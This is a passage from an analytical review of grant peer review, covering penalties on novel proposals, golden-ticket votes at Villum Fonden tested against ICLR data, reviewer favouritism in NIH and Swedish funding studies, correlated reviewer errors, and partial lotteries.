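This is understandable for a single project, but a funder supports many. If it paid for 100 projects with the same odds as the drug trial, and their results were independent, it could expect an average value of 30 with a standard deviation of 60/√100, or 6. The chance that all 100 would fail is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. A reviewer who marks down each proposal because it will probably fail is therefore guarding against a risk that the funder hardly faces. The argument is weaker if the projects depend on the same assumption, because a hundred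 trials based on one mistaken theory of dementia could all fail.

If reviewers marked down uncertainty, the conventional drug trial would lose many more points than the novel noise study. This would explain lower scores for novel proposals only to the extent that they are riskier or look riskier to reviewers. The ERC has since removed feasibility from the first step of its evaluation because its Scientific Council thought it was counterproductive for high-risk projects.

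### Reviewers or applicants

Researchers with original ideas seem to apply for grants at least as often as others, so the evidence does not fit the explanation that novel proposals score badly because these researchers stay away and leave weaker ones to apply. Among Sinergia applicants, 17% were novel scientists, compared with 5% of other active researchers at Swiss universities. Most of that difference reflects novel scientists' stronger records, but after adjustment they were still about 15% more likely to apply. ERC applicants' papers were as likely to be highly novel as the world average, and Veugelers and colleagues cite French research in which novel scientists applied more often but were no more likely to win.

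However, original researchers may score lower on average because they are more willing to apply. If they enter competitions with half-formed plans while cautious researchers wait until theirs are ready, more of their proposals will be weak, and a fair panel will give them lower scores. The Swiss and European studies cannot rule this out because they did not measure the quality of the plans. The medical school's reviewers, at least, could not have been reacting to names or reputations.

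Reviewing can also change what applicants do next. Among early-career researchers who reached the ERC's second stage and failed, the share producing highly novel papers fell over the following years. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that these researchers learned that novelty is not rewarded. A shortage of money may also have pushed them towards safer work. If panels do discourage people in this way, they would be partly responsible for a later lack of novel applications.

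Panels may penalize new ideas without any reviewer intending it, because groups may give too much weight to criticism. Wang reports that Lane and colleagues (2022) found that negative information from one reviewer counts disproportionately in group evaluation. Suppose four panel members score one proposal 9, 9, 9 and 3 and another 8, 8, 7 and 7, on a scale where 9 is best. Both average 7.5. If the discussion gives each proposal's lowest score double weight, the divisive proposal falls to 6.6 and the other only to 7.4.

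Overweighting the harshest reviewer would work against novel proposals if reviewers disagreed more about them than about others, but they do not seem to. At the medical school, scores for novel proposals were no more spread out than the rest. Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) studied peer review at 49 journals and, according to Wang, found that reviewers disagreed about novel manuscripts roughly as much as conventional ones. However, in an experiment by Gallo and Schmaling (2022), which Wang also describes, 605 experienced reviewers read mock review statements, and their scores varied more when the statements described higher risk. Overweighting the harshest reviewer should therefore hurt risky proposals more than merely novel ones. It also cannot explain the penalty at the medical school, because reviewers there never met.

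The journal evidence is a useful check on the idea that novelty by itself unsettles experts. Those who think panels are biased against new ideas can reply that journals, unlike grant panels, judge finished work. Boudreau and colleagues' explanation depends on this difference. They suggest that experts misjudge very novel proposals because they apply what they know to a case it doesn't fit. A finished paper shows whether an unusual combination of methods worked, so reviewers have much less to guess.

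Unlike grant reviewers, journal reviewers are also not spending a research budget. Bornmann and Schweiger (2025), in *Reforming research funding*, suggest that reviewers reject high-risk proposals partly because failure would seem a waste of money, and that they might accept more unconventional work if asked to judge only the study's design. They offer no data, but the idea could be tested at journals that review study plans before researchers collect data and promise to publish the results whatever they turn out to be. If reviewers of these plans marked down novelty as much as grant reviewers do, the cause would probably be the difficulty of judging unfinished work. If they marked it down less, concern about wasting money would be the more likely explanation.

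### Telling a mistake from sound caution

To find out whether panels are wrong to mark down novel proposals, a funder would have to look beyond the scores and compare the later results of novel and conventional proposals that received the same score. Suppose it follows all the funded proposals that scored 7 and rates the value of their results. If the novel ones average 40 and the conventional ones 30, reviewers were too hard on novelty. If both average 30, the reviewers' caution was sound. If the novel ones average 20 and the conventional ones 30, reviewers were too generous to the novel ones, even if they gave novel proposals lower scores overall.

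Like any good test of a panel, the comparison would need to include some proposals from below the funding line, perhaps chosen by lottery. It should also measure novelty from the proposals themselves, count projects that produced nothing, and run long enough to capture work that is slow to be recognized.

A separate experiment could test whether reviewers judge proposals differently when told how novel they are. Boudreau and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a statistic on each proposal's novelty. A funder could give it to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers and see whether they scored the most novel proposals higher than the other reviewers did. Higher scores would show that reviewers can be more lenient, but the funder would need the projects' results to judge whether the leniency was warranted.

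Such a comparison would need to be large because results vary so much between projects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, a funder would need almost 400 novel projects and as many conventional ones with matching scores. Sinergia made 114 awards in five years, about ten of them to teams with a novel leader, so funders of that size would have to pool their records.

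## Whether one enthusiastic reviewer knows better than the average

If panels mark down unusual proposals, a funder could adopt a golden ticket rule, which lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal the rest of the panel would reject. Supporters argue that averaging scores favours proposals nobody dislikes over some that one expert rightly champions. Others argue that a lone high score is mostly noise, which averaging is meant to remove.

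### What a lone high score could mean

Suppose four reviewers score proposals from 1 to 9 (9 is best), and the typical proposal deserves a 5. Proposal P gets 9, 5, 5 and 5, and proposal Q gets four 6s, so both average 6. Proposal R gets 7, 7, 6 and 6, an average of 6.5, and just misses the funding line.

If reviewers' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and single-reviewer agreement is 0.2, the average of four scores has a reliability of 0.5. The best estimate of a proposal's quality is then halfway between 5 and its average score, which is 5.5 for P and Q and 5.75 for R. The 9 has already raised P's average, and its distance from the other scores adds no information. A funder with money for one more project should therefore choose R.

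The answer could change if the other three reviewers made the same mistake, perhaps because P relies on a method that only the enthusiast knows well. P could then be much better than R. But the enthusiast could equally be the only reviewer who missed a fatal flaw.

If lone enthusiastic reviewers tend to know something the others don't, the proposals they support should turn out better than other proposals with the same average score. If their enthusiasm is noise, the two groups should do equally well. The groups could also do equally well on average while the proposals with a lone supporter produce more failures and more exceptional results, which would matter to a funder looking for breakthroughs.

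Many scientists seem to see some promise in projects that reviewers disagree about. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants to rank real project abstracts, each shown with invented scores from 30 reviewers. The researchers would accept an average score 0.1 points lower if the variance of the scores rose by 1. P's scores have a variance of 3, so the researchers would treat P as about 0.3 points better than Q. They favored disagreement most in projects close to their own field. Because the scores were invented, the experiment can show only what scientists believe about disagreement, not whether they are right.

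### The decisive vote at Villum Fonden

Since 2017, the private Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given reviewers a golden ticket in its Villum Experiment programme. Consensus panels may exclude breakthrough ideas that at first seem unripe, too risky or even naive, according to the foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025* (2025). Reviewers do not know who the applicants are. Applicants can ask for up to 2 million Danish kroner for up to two years, according to the foundation's *Villum Experiment*.

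Villum Fonden's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025) describes a panel of 21 international members who have no connection to Danish research institutions and never meet. Three of them independently rate each application for originality, impact and appropriateness, and each member can cast one "decisive vote". The foundation ranks the fundable applications by their ratings, disqualifies any whose applicants fail a CV check, and "strives to grant" every application with a decisive vote. According to an earlier account from the foundation, the board must make strong arguments to reject such an idea, so a decisive vote nearly guarantees funding.

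These votes can decide a large share of the awards. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, a research synthesis, reports that reviewers chose 31% of the grants this way in one cycle. Svennevig (2025) reported for the University of Southern Denmark that the foundation made 52 awards in 2025, so 21 votes could have decided at most 40% of them.

Some of those projects would have won anyway. *Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) distinguishes tickets that reviewers use before learning their colleagues' opinions, as at Villum Fonden, from tickets they use during or after a panel discussion. Reviewers who use a ticket early are free of the group's influence but may waste it on a proposal that everyone likes. Waiting can prevent that, but strong objections from the other reviewers may then discourage them from using the ticket.

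Research on the programme has mostly asked grantees about their experience. In *Fun and less fun funding* (Kjær and Høg, 2023), scientists volunteered that work on these grants was fun and work on mainstream grants less so. They found the conditions less intrusive and closer to their ideal of scientific work. *Risk-taking and research funding* (Bloch and colleagues, 2026) uses interviews and surveys to examine how grantees perceived risk. Wang points out that asking grantees cannot show whether the decisive vote picks better projects than another rule would. Grantees may also be responding to the anonymity, the small grants or the less intrusive conditions, all of which came with the vote.

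### A test on 10,625 rejected papers

Funders rarely know what became of the proposals they rejected, so Wang tested golden tickets with data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference that publishes reviews of both rejected and accepted papers. Three to five reviewers score each paper. The main analysis covers 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020, when the conference used an unusual scoring scale.

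Wang imagined that the conference had a few extra places each year and ranked the rejected papers by several rules to see which papers would have filled those places. The rule for lone support used the gap between a paper's highest and second-highest scores, adjusted for its average score and number of reviewers. Wang then compared the rules by citation percentile, which ranks each paper among that year's submissions by its citations after about two years. The table shows how many percentile points each rule gained over a lottery among the rejected papers, with 95% intervals in brackets.

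| Rule for filling the extra places | Places equal to 1% of acceptances | Places equal to 10% of acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 10.7 (2.7 to 16.0) | 6.6 (4.1 to 8.7) |
| Highest single score | 9.2 (2.1 to 16.3) | 5.6 (3.6 to 8.5) |
| Largest variance in scores | 0.7 (−6.3 to 8.9) | 1.9 (−0.3 to 4.3) |
| Strongest lone support | 3.8 (−6.6 to 10.4) | −1.1 (−3.6 to 1.0) |

With the larger number of places, selecting by average score beat selecting by lone support by 7.75 points (4.35 to 11.09), or about 0.3 standard deviations. The gap grew to between 8.8 and 12.2 points when Wang left out recent conferences or counted citations over three years. Lone support did about as well as the lottery, to within five points either way, but Wang chose that margin after seeing preliminary results. With the smaller number of places, which may be closer to how a scarce ticket works,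 the data are too noisy to show whether lone support or the average score does better.

In a second, more direct test of the disputed claim, Wang paired rejected papers from the same year with the same average score and number of reviewers. In each pair, one paper had at least one score high enough for acceptance and the other had none. Across the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, the papers with such a score ranked only 0.17 percentile points higher in citations (−2.60 to 2.76). The noise view predicts this result, although the interval does not rule out a small advantage.

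Such support was also too common to identify a few neglected papers. About 62% of the rejected papers had at least one score high enough for acceptance. In Swiss data that Wang cites, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals (22%) had at least one vote above the funding line.

The highest single score did nearly as well as the average, but papers with one very high score also tend to have good averages, and the advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the average. A reviewer who spends a golden ticket on a personal favourite may therefore choose well mainly because colleagues also rated it fairly highly. Golden tickets are meant for the harder task of picking good proposals that colleagues disliked.

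Choosing the papers whose review scores varied most beat choosing those with a lone supporter by 3.0 points (0.5 to 6.0). Variance is high when one reviewer loves a paper, but also when one reviewer hates a paper that the others like. Papers of the second kind may have done better, in which case a funder would gain more from discounting a lone critic than from empowering a lone supporter. Wang did not test that explanation. Choosing by variance also did not clearly beat the lottery.

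### Missing citations, finished papers and scarce votes

Wang could find citation data for only 69.8% of the rejected papers. Coverage was at least 96% for conferences up to 2021 but between 55% and 61% from 2022 on. If the missing papers were the ones that lone supporters were right about, the comparison would be misleading. For lone support to beat the lottery by five points, the 231 of its 686 choices without citation data would have to rank about 18 points above the average rejected paper with known citations, which seems unlikely but possible. Reassuringly, the average score had a larger advantage, 11 points, in the years up to 2022, when 86% of the papers had citation data.

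Findings about the review of papers may not apply to grant proposals. An expert's special insight may matter less in judging a finished paper than in judging a plan. Authors can also revise a rejected paper in response to criticism, while a rejected proposal may never become a project.

A high score also differs from a deliberate vote, because a reviewer might give an 8 to five papers but use their only ticket on one. That choice could carry information the scores lack. Some lone high scores may come from generous reviewers, and Wang could not adjust for this because ICLR gives reviewers a new alias for every paper. A limit of one ticket each would stop generous reviewers from having more influence than strict ones. This probably makes only a modest difference, because Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers' general harshness explained very little of the disagreement in Norway. The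 scores may also include changes that reviewers made during discussion, so the data could be missing some early enthusiasm.

Average percentiles can also hide rare successes. Suppose a ticket rule selects nine papers at the 45th percentile and one at the 99.9th, while another rule selects ten at the 55th. The ticket rule has the lower average, about 50, even if its one success has more citations than the other rule's ten papers combined. Supporters of golden tickets care most about such cases, and Wang acknowledges that the study does not settle them.

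### Disagreement among funded projects

The earlier study *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* looked for signs of these rare successes among the 227 funded applications in the AIBS programme. It compared citations with the standard deviation and range of reviewers' scores. The average score predicted citations, but neither measure of disagreement did. Citations varied no more among applications that divided the panel, and if anything slightly less. This counts against the idea that disagreement marks projects likely either to fail or to succeed spectacularly.

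However, the sample contains hardly any lone supporters. Only 11% of applications won funding, and one with a single enthusiastic reviewer would seldom have had a high enough average score. Among funded applications, disagreement correlated 0.80 with the worst score and only 0.05 with the best. The study therefore mostly tested whether a lone critic is a good sign, and it provides little evidence about golden tickets, which depend on lone supporters.

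The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) provides better evidence about proposals with a champion. It hires technical experts for three-year terms as programme directors, who read the external reviews but need not follow the scores. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. Each had about three reviews, with scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

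Directors often departed from the scores. Of 165 completed projects, 55% would not have been funded if each programme had funded the same number of proposals strictly by average score. A proposal's chance of funding rose by 16 percentage points for each extra point in its best score, while its worst score made no clear difference. Directors were looking for proposals that at least one reviewer strongly supported, and did not seem to mind if others objected. They also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative" over others with the same average score.

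Goldstein and Kearney found no clear difference in early results between the projects that directors had funded despite low average scores and the other funded projects. The low-scoring projects were 5.5 percentage points less likely to have produced a paper, 2.6 points more likely to have led to a patent application and 3.1 points more likely to have reached a market milestone such as private investment or a commercial product. These differences are all well within the margin of error. Projects funded despite a very low score from at least one reviewer were 14 points less likely to have led to a patent application, but in 15 comparisons, one or two such differences could easily arise by chance.

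This is weaker evidence for discretion than it appears. Suppose scores correlate 0.2 with results and the rescued projects had scored one standard deviation lower than the others. The rescued projects would then be about 10 percentage points less likely to produce a paper, and a sample of this size would detect such a gap only about one time in four. Directors could therefore have chosen no better than chance among low-scoring proposals, and the data might still have shown no harm. Goldstein and Kearney also had no results for the high-scoring proposals that directors passed over, and most projects were too recent to have changed the energy industry.

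A programme director is in a different position from a reviewer with a golden ticket. The director reads every review, sees the applicant's reply, can discount reviewers writing outside their field, and can choose projects that try different approaches to the same problem. A reviewer at Villum Fonden sees only some of the applications and none of the other reviews. If discretion works at ARPA-E, it may be because directors have this wider view.

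### Trials at the US National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF) may provide a more direct test. Its technology directorate described a golden ticket in 2023. That year, NSF also agreed to test new ways of reviewing proposals with the Institute for Progress, a think tank that has urged agencies to try golden tickets. As of October 2025, Feliciani could find no public report on NSF's progress. NSF's budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposes trials, according to Wang.

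In September 2026 NSF also announced an Office of Metascience, which will use scientific methods to study how the agency funds research. It is part of the NSF director's office and works across all of NSF's directorates. The office promises to share its experiments and findings publicly, according to NSF's *Office of Metascience (OD/OMS)*.

Wang recommends comparing golden tickets with other ways of spending the same money. For example, each time a reviewer used a ticket, NSF could also fund the highest-scoring proposal that missed the funding line, and later compare the two groups. NSF would need to record whether each ticket changed the decision, and to decide beforehand what results would count as success.

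The main obstacle is the small number of tickets, and Feliciani sees no way around it. If about 16 of Villum Fonden's 52 yearly awards came from decisive votes, the foundation would need some 18 years of grants for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between those projects and the others. Rare successes are even harder to study. A trial would need about 2,300 ticket projects and as many runners-up to detect a doubling, from 1% to 2%, in the share of projects that reach the top 1%. Detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% in the share that reach the top 5% would take about 430 of each, which several funders could manage if they ran the same trial and pooled their results.

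## Reviewers close to the work: knowledge and favouritism

A reviewer who champions a proposal that the other panellists dismiss may be the only one who understands its method, or may be a friend of the applicant. Funders can't easily get expert judgement without risking favouritism, because reviewers who know a line of research well usually know the researchers working on it.

### Topic, applicant and fellow panel members

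Suppose a panel is considering a proposal on how bats navigate, and one member studies bats. She may know that another laboratory tried the main experiment and failed, which a general biologist would miss. But after twenty years of studying bats, she may also overrate the subject's importance or see the applicant as a rival. Danielle Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, quotes an NIH reviewer from a specialised field who admits to thinking that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science".

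If the bat researcher also supervised the applicant's doctorate, she is close to the applicant. She knows whether this person finishes projects and reports awkward results, which a CV doesn't show. She also has reason to be generous, because a former student's success reflects well on her. With both kinds of closeness, the knowledge and the bias come from the same experience.

Two panel members who trained in the same laboratory and often publish together learn little about a proposal from knowing each other, but they are more likely to make the same mistake about it, and each has a reason not to offend the other. This can be true even if they are not friends. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) separates favouritism from the effects of belonging to the same school of thought.

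### Close panel members at NIH

Li measured how reviewers' closeness to an applicant's work affected funding decisions on 93,558 R01 grant applications that NIH panels reviewed between 1992 and 2005. Li counted panel members as close if they had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Personal ties played little part, because NIH barred an applicant's co-authors, advisers and colleagues from discussing the application or voting on it.

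A simple comparison would mislead, since leading scientists collect more citations and probably write better proposals. Li avoided this problem by using the make-up of the panels. An average meeting had 17 permanent members, who served four-year terms, and 13 temporary ones. The two groups had similar publication records, and many people served in both roles at different times. But permanent members had more influence, because each typically gave the first assessment of eight to ten applications, compared with one or two for a temporary member. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who were close to the same total number of members but to different numbers of permanent ones.

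Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. R01 applicants have to present such advanced preliminary results that they often publish the work even if NIH turns them down. Li matched the title of each application to papers the applicant published within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted their later citations. NIH's institutes had different funding cutoffs, so some applications won grants while others with the same score did not. The two groups had similar citation counts, which suggests that the grants did not inflate the counts.

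Bias and knowledge should affect decisions differently. Bias gives any applicant with a close reviewer a better chance, whatever the quality of their work. Knowledge makes the panel respond more strongly to quality, so a close reviewer helps good applicants and hurts weak ones.

Li found evidence of both knowledge and favouritism. One more close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of about 21%. About 0.5 points of this increase was unrelated to quality, which Li attributes to bias. That part raised an applicant's chance as much as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality would. The chance of funding also rose by 0.67 points for every 100 later citations if the applicant had no close permanent member, and by 1.09 points if the applicant had one. A close permanent member therefore added about 0.5 points for an application whose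 papers earned no citations, compared with almost 1.8 points for one whose papers earned 300.

Citations predicted funding better for close applicants than for others. Li uses this result to answer the objection that the bonus is not bias, because close reviewers may recognise good work that the rest of the field undervalues. If that were the explanation, citations would predict funding less well for close applicants. It is harder to dismiss the usual doubt about citations, that close reviewers may share the tastes of the scientists who later cite the work.

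There is also little evidence on whether close reviewers catch bad proposals. The final version of the study used a stricter match between papers and applications, and at least three-quarters of the applications had no matching citations, so the measure could hardly distinguish mediocre proposals from bad ones. The measure is more informative about the best work. Applications that led to papers among the most cited of their year gained 2.1 percentage points from each extra close permanent member, compared with about 0.35 for the rest.

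### What removing close reviewers would change

To estimate the net effect, Li simulated what NIH would have funded if its panels had treated applicants close to permanent members like everyone else. This removes both the bias and the knowledge. In the simulation, the number of close applicants who won grants fell by 4.5%, and the funded projects as a whole produced 2–3% fewer papers and citations.

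The loss is small partly because only about 5% of the grants went to someone else. About 2,500 applications switched between success and failure, and since the number of awards stayed the same, this changed the recipients of roughly 1,250 of the 24,404 grants. For that to reduce total output by 2–3%, the displaced grants must on average have produced more than their replacements, by about half the output of an average grant.

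The published version is a little more cautious. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding close reviewers at around 3%. However, the simulation left these reviewers on the panel and only subtracted their estimated effect. A real funder would have to replace them, and the result would depend on the replacements it found.

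Differences between panels mattered more than closeness did. An application one standard deviation better was 6.3% more likely to win a grant at the median panel and 13.3% more likely at the 75th-percentile panel. In the worst quarter or so of panels, better applications were less likely to succeed. Removing the effects of closeness lowered the median to 4.7%. A funder would probably gain more from finding out why some panels choose badly than from adjusting its rules on closeness.

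Li's simulation also takes the applications as given, though bias may change who applies. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, a Kellogg Insight article, Li points out that researchers who expect a panel to be biased against their field or institution may put less effort into their research and applications. Li told the American Economic Association that a clubby field could discourage students from minorities or rural institutions from entering it. If so, the estimate of 2–3% of citations understates the harm from favouritism, but nobody has measured by how much.

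### Specialists who are harder to please

Closeness to a topic can also make reviewers harsher, as Boudreau and colleagues found in their experiment with anonymous proposals. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, by Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, found a similar pattern among 1,044 reviewers, with those who rated their own expertise more highly tending to be harsher. These reviewers knew who the applicants were, according to The Scientist's *Tough Crowd*. Because they rated themselves, the harsher ones may have been more confident rather than more knowledgeable. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) looked for the same pattern in a sample about a sixth as large and found at most a marginal difference.

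This may be compatible with Li's finding that NIH panels favoured close applicants, because the two studies measured different things. Li's close reviewers had found the applicant's work useful enough to cite, whereas a self-declared expert may think little of the applicant's approach. Li also saw only the panel's combined score and the funding decision, not individual reviewers' scores. A specialist could score every proposal in the field harshly and still persuade colleagues that the field deserves the money.

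Thelwall and colleagues point out that because specialists score more harshly, a proposal that no specialist reads has an advantage over one that a specialist reads. Suppose specialists score equally good work one point lower than other reviewers do. With three reviewers, a proposal read by two specialists would average two-thirds of a point less than an equally good one read by none, which could easily decide the outcome near the funding line. A funder can avoid most of the problem by giving every proposal the same number of specialists, since harshness does no damage when every proposal faces the same amount of it.

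### Ties to applicants in Sweden

Ties between reviewers and applicants are harder to study, since funders rarely release named applicants' scores. In 1995 a Swedish court ruled that the scores given by the country's Medical Research Council were public documents. Wennerås and Wold (1997) used them in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* to study 114 applicants for 20 postdoctoral fellowships. Committees of five rated each applicant's scientific competence from 0 to 4, along with the relevance of the research and the quality of its methods. The council also recorded whether an applicant had a tie to a committee member.

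Applicants with a tie had better publication records on average, but their scores were higher than those records could explain. They received 0.22 more points for competence than people of the same sex and scientific productivity. The committees multiplied the three ratings, so this raised a typical applicant's total by about 9%. An applicant without a tie needed the equivalent of almost three more papers in *Nature* or *Science* to make up the difference. Women faced a similar penalty of 0.21 points.

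The council barred committee members from scoring applicants they had ties to, so the extra points must have come from the other members. Wennerås and Wold infer that these colleagues were compensating for the missing favourable score. If they are right, the rule against conflicts of interest failed because the committee members were close to one another.

Other explanations are possible. Only about 14 applicants had a tie, and the committee may have known of merits that a list of publications leaves out. Sandström and Thelwall (2026) used the same competition to test automated scoring in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* Citing a 2025 reanalysis by Sandström and Riis, they note that the panels also seemed to consider the host laboratory, though this was not a formal criterion. If applicants with ties were going to better laboratories, part of their bonus may have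 reflected the panels' judgement of the laboratory. Wennerås and Wold adjusted for the applicant's university, which would only partly account for differences between laboratories.

A replication published in 2008 makes chance a less likely explanation. It used new applications for Swedish medical funding and adjusted for differences between committees and between fields. The gap between the sexes had reversed, with women scoring 10% higher than comparable men. But both men and women with a tie to a reviewer still scored about 15% higher than comparable applicants without one.

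Neither Swedish study could rule out that people with ties were better in some way the data missed. Spain's academic promotion committees offer a cleaner comparison because the authorities drew their members by lot. Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015) found that candidates were more likely to be promoted when the draw gave them an evaluator they already knew. Chance determined which of these candidates got such an evaluator, so unmeasured differences in merit cannot explain the result.

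### When reviewers share their errors

If the Swedish committee members were favouring one another's protégés, the bonus was an error they shared. Reviewers who trained together or believe the same theory can also share honest mistakes.

Suppose that each reviewer's error has the same variance and that any two reviewers' errors correlate at r. A fraction r of the variance is then common to everyone, and the remaining 1 − r is personal. Averaging k reviewers divides only the personal part by k, so the variance of the average error, as a fraction of one reviewer's, is

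r + (1 − r)/k = (1 + (k − 1) × r)/k

With independent reviewers, the fraction would be 1 divided by their number. The panel is therefore worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent reviewers. Five reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 5/3, or about 1.7. As k grows, the figure approaches 1/r, so no number of such reviewers is worth more than two independent ones.

| Correlation between reviewers' errors | 3 reviewers are worth | 5 reviewers are worth | 10 reviewers are worth | Upper limit |
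|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

A funder that looked only at agreement would get the opposite impression, because shared errors raise measured agreement just as differences in true quality do. Suppose each reviewer's errors have four times the variance of true quality, and compare a panel of five whose errors are independent with another five whose errors correlate at 0.5.

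| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two reviewers | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Correlation of one reviewer's score with true quality | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Apparent reliability of the average of five | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Correlation of that average with true quality | 0.75 | 0.54 |

Agreement in the second panel is three times as high, but its members are individually no more accurate and its average score is a worse guide to quality. High agreement in a like-minded panel is therefore weak evidence of good judgement. Sandström and Thelwall's results imply a correlation of about 0.6 between reviewers in the Swedish competition, compared with 0.24 between external reviewers in Britain. The Swedish reviewers may have agreed more because they were better judges or because they had the same favourites.

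Adding an outsider helps a like-minded panel even if the outsider is fairly bad at the job. Suppose the second panel has only four of its members and can add one more. A fifth insider would reduce the variance of the average error from 2.5 to 2.4 times the variance of true quality. An outsider with independent errors would reduce it further, as long as the variance of those errors was less than five times that of an insider's.

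No funder seems to have published an estimate of r, but one could get a rough estimate by having a second group with different training score the same proposals. If insiders' scores correlate 0.6 with one another but only 0.2 with outsiders', the gap of 0.4 reflects what insiders share with one another but not with outsiders. This may be shared error or specialist knowledge that the outsiders lack, and one could tell which only from the results of the projects.

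Reviewers can also come to share errors during the review itself, even if they weren't close beforehand. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports an experiment in which 369 evaluators saw other people's scores and could then revise their own. They responded more to criticism than to praise, and it made no measurable difference whether the scores came from people in similar or distant fields. Panels therefore need to record each reviewer's scores before showing them to the others, even when the reviewers are strangers.

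### When excluding close reviewers helps

Excluding close reviewers improves a panel's choices only if their favouritism does more damage than the extra mistakes their replacements make. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, a distant reviewer's errors have a variance of 4, and a close reviewer's have a variance of 2. Suppose also that the close reviewer knows half the applicants and adds a bonus b to their scores. This adds b²/4 to the variance of the close reviewer's errors, so the close reviewer remains more accurate until b reaches about 2.8, where both variances equal 4. When individual reviewers are this unreliable, favouritism has to be large to outweigh a modest advantage in knowledge.

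The balance between knowledge and favouritism changes when all the reviewers favour the same applicants. Averaging the scores of five close reviewers reduces the variance of their other errors to 0.4 but does not reduce the bonus, b, that they give those applicants. For five distant reviewers with independent errors, the variance of the average error is 0.8, so they do better when b exceeds about 1.3. A funder therefore has more reason to break up a closely connected panel than to remove one well-connected specialist from a mixed one. It also has more reason to exclude a reviewer for a tie to the applicant than for knowing the topic, provided someone else on the panel can follow the method.

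Excluding reviewers close to the work does harm where a field is so small that their replacements cannot judge the work. It also achieves little if the reviewers know every applicant about equally well, because favouring them all equally doesn't change the ranking, and the funder would lose the reviewers' knowledge. Applicants from outside the reviewers' circle would still be at a disadvantage, though, and some may have decided not to apply.

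When a tie does justify excluding a panel member, the Swedish evidence suggests that barring that member from scoring is not enough. The funder could send the application to a different panel instead. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey of ways to prevent manipulation of peer assessment, describes dividing reviewers into groups so that nobody judges anyone with whom they have a declared conflict. Undeclared ties are harder to deal with. The survey cites work by Hussam and colleagues (2022) in which paying assessors for accuracy discouraged them from favouring family and friends, even though the organisers did not know who had ties to whom.

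When a reviewer is close to a proposal's topic, a funder could ask them for a written account of what others have tried and whether the method works, and leave the scoring to the rest of the panel. This keeps some of the reviewer's knowledge, but they can slant an account as well as a score. In the mathematical model behind Li's study, a panel keeps listening to a biased adviser as long as the bias is small. Beyond a certain point, the adviser would recommend nearly everything in the field, so the panel could no longer use the advice to tell good proposals from favoured ones and would do better to ignore it.

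## The argument for drawing lots among good proposals

A funder that cannot rid its reviewers of favouritism could give them less to decide. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, propose this for NIH in the form of a partial lottery, in which experts screen proposals and chance decides among those that pass. With money for 10% of applications, reviewers might pass the best 20–30%, and a computer would pick the winners. Applications that passed but lost would go into the next draw four months later, and each researcher could enter only one application per draw. The case for this rests on four premises and a conclusion:

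1. Panels can remove weak proposals.
2. They cannot reliably rank the good ones.
3. Ranking the good ones finely costs more than it gains.
4. Chance has no favourites.
5. Chance should therefore decide among the good proposals.

Fang and Casadevall expect some savings but consider fairness the main advantage. When money is scarce, one hostile reviewer can keep an application from being funded, and they describe the present system as "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random".

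### The pass mark keeps the panel's biases

The evidence on agreement broadly supports the first premise, but a lottery still needs a pass mark, and some proposals will land on the wrong side of it. An applicant loses less from such a mistake under a lottery. If 25% of applications pass and 10% of all applications win, an applicant who wrongly falls below the mark loses a 40% chance of a grant instead of the grant itself.

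Bias also affects who gets into the draw. Fang and Casadevall write that any woman or minority applicant with a meritorious application would have an equal chance of funding, but reviewers still decide which applications are meritorious. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and reviewers unfairly mark down one small group by half a standard deviation. If the funder funds the top 10%, only 3.7% of that group win. If the top 25% enter a draw for the same money, 12% of the group get in and 4.8% win. The draw raises the group's chances from 37% to 48% of everyone else's, which leaves most of the gap.

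The Justice Everywhere blog post *Funding Research Randomly*, about a philosophy article of the same name, says that anyone who finds the remaining bias intolerable would have to drop the reviewers altogether. The post's author rejects dropping them because it would lower the chance of funding the best research. Roumbanis (2024) accepts it in *New Arguments for a pure lottery in Research Funding*, but notes that most supporters of lotteries want experts to screen proposals first.

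### A weak signal still beats chance

The second premise is true only if "reliably" is read strictly. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV* objects that peer review does substantially better than chance, especially for the papers with the most impact. Even if scores correlate only weakly with results, funding the top tenth of proposals produces better results on average than drawing the same number by lot from the top quarter.

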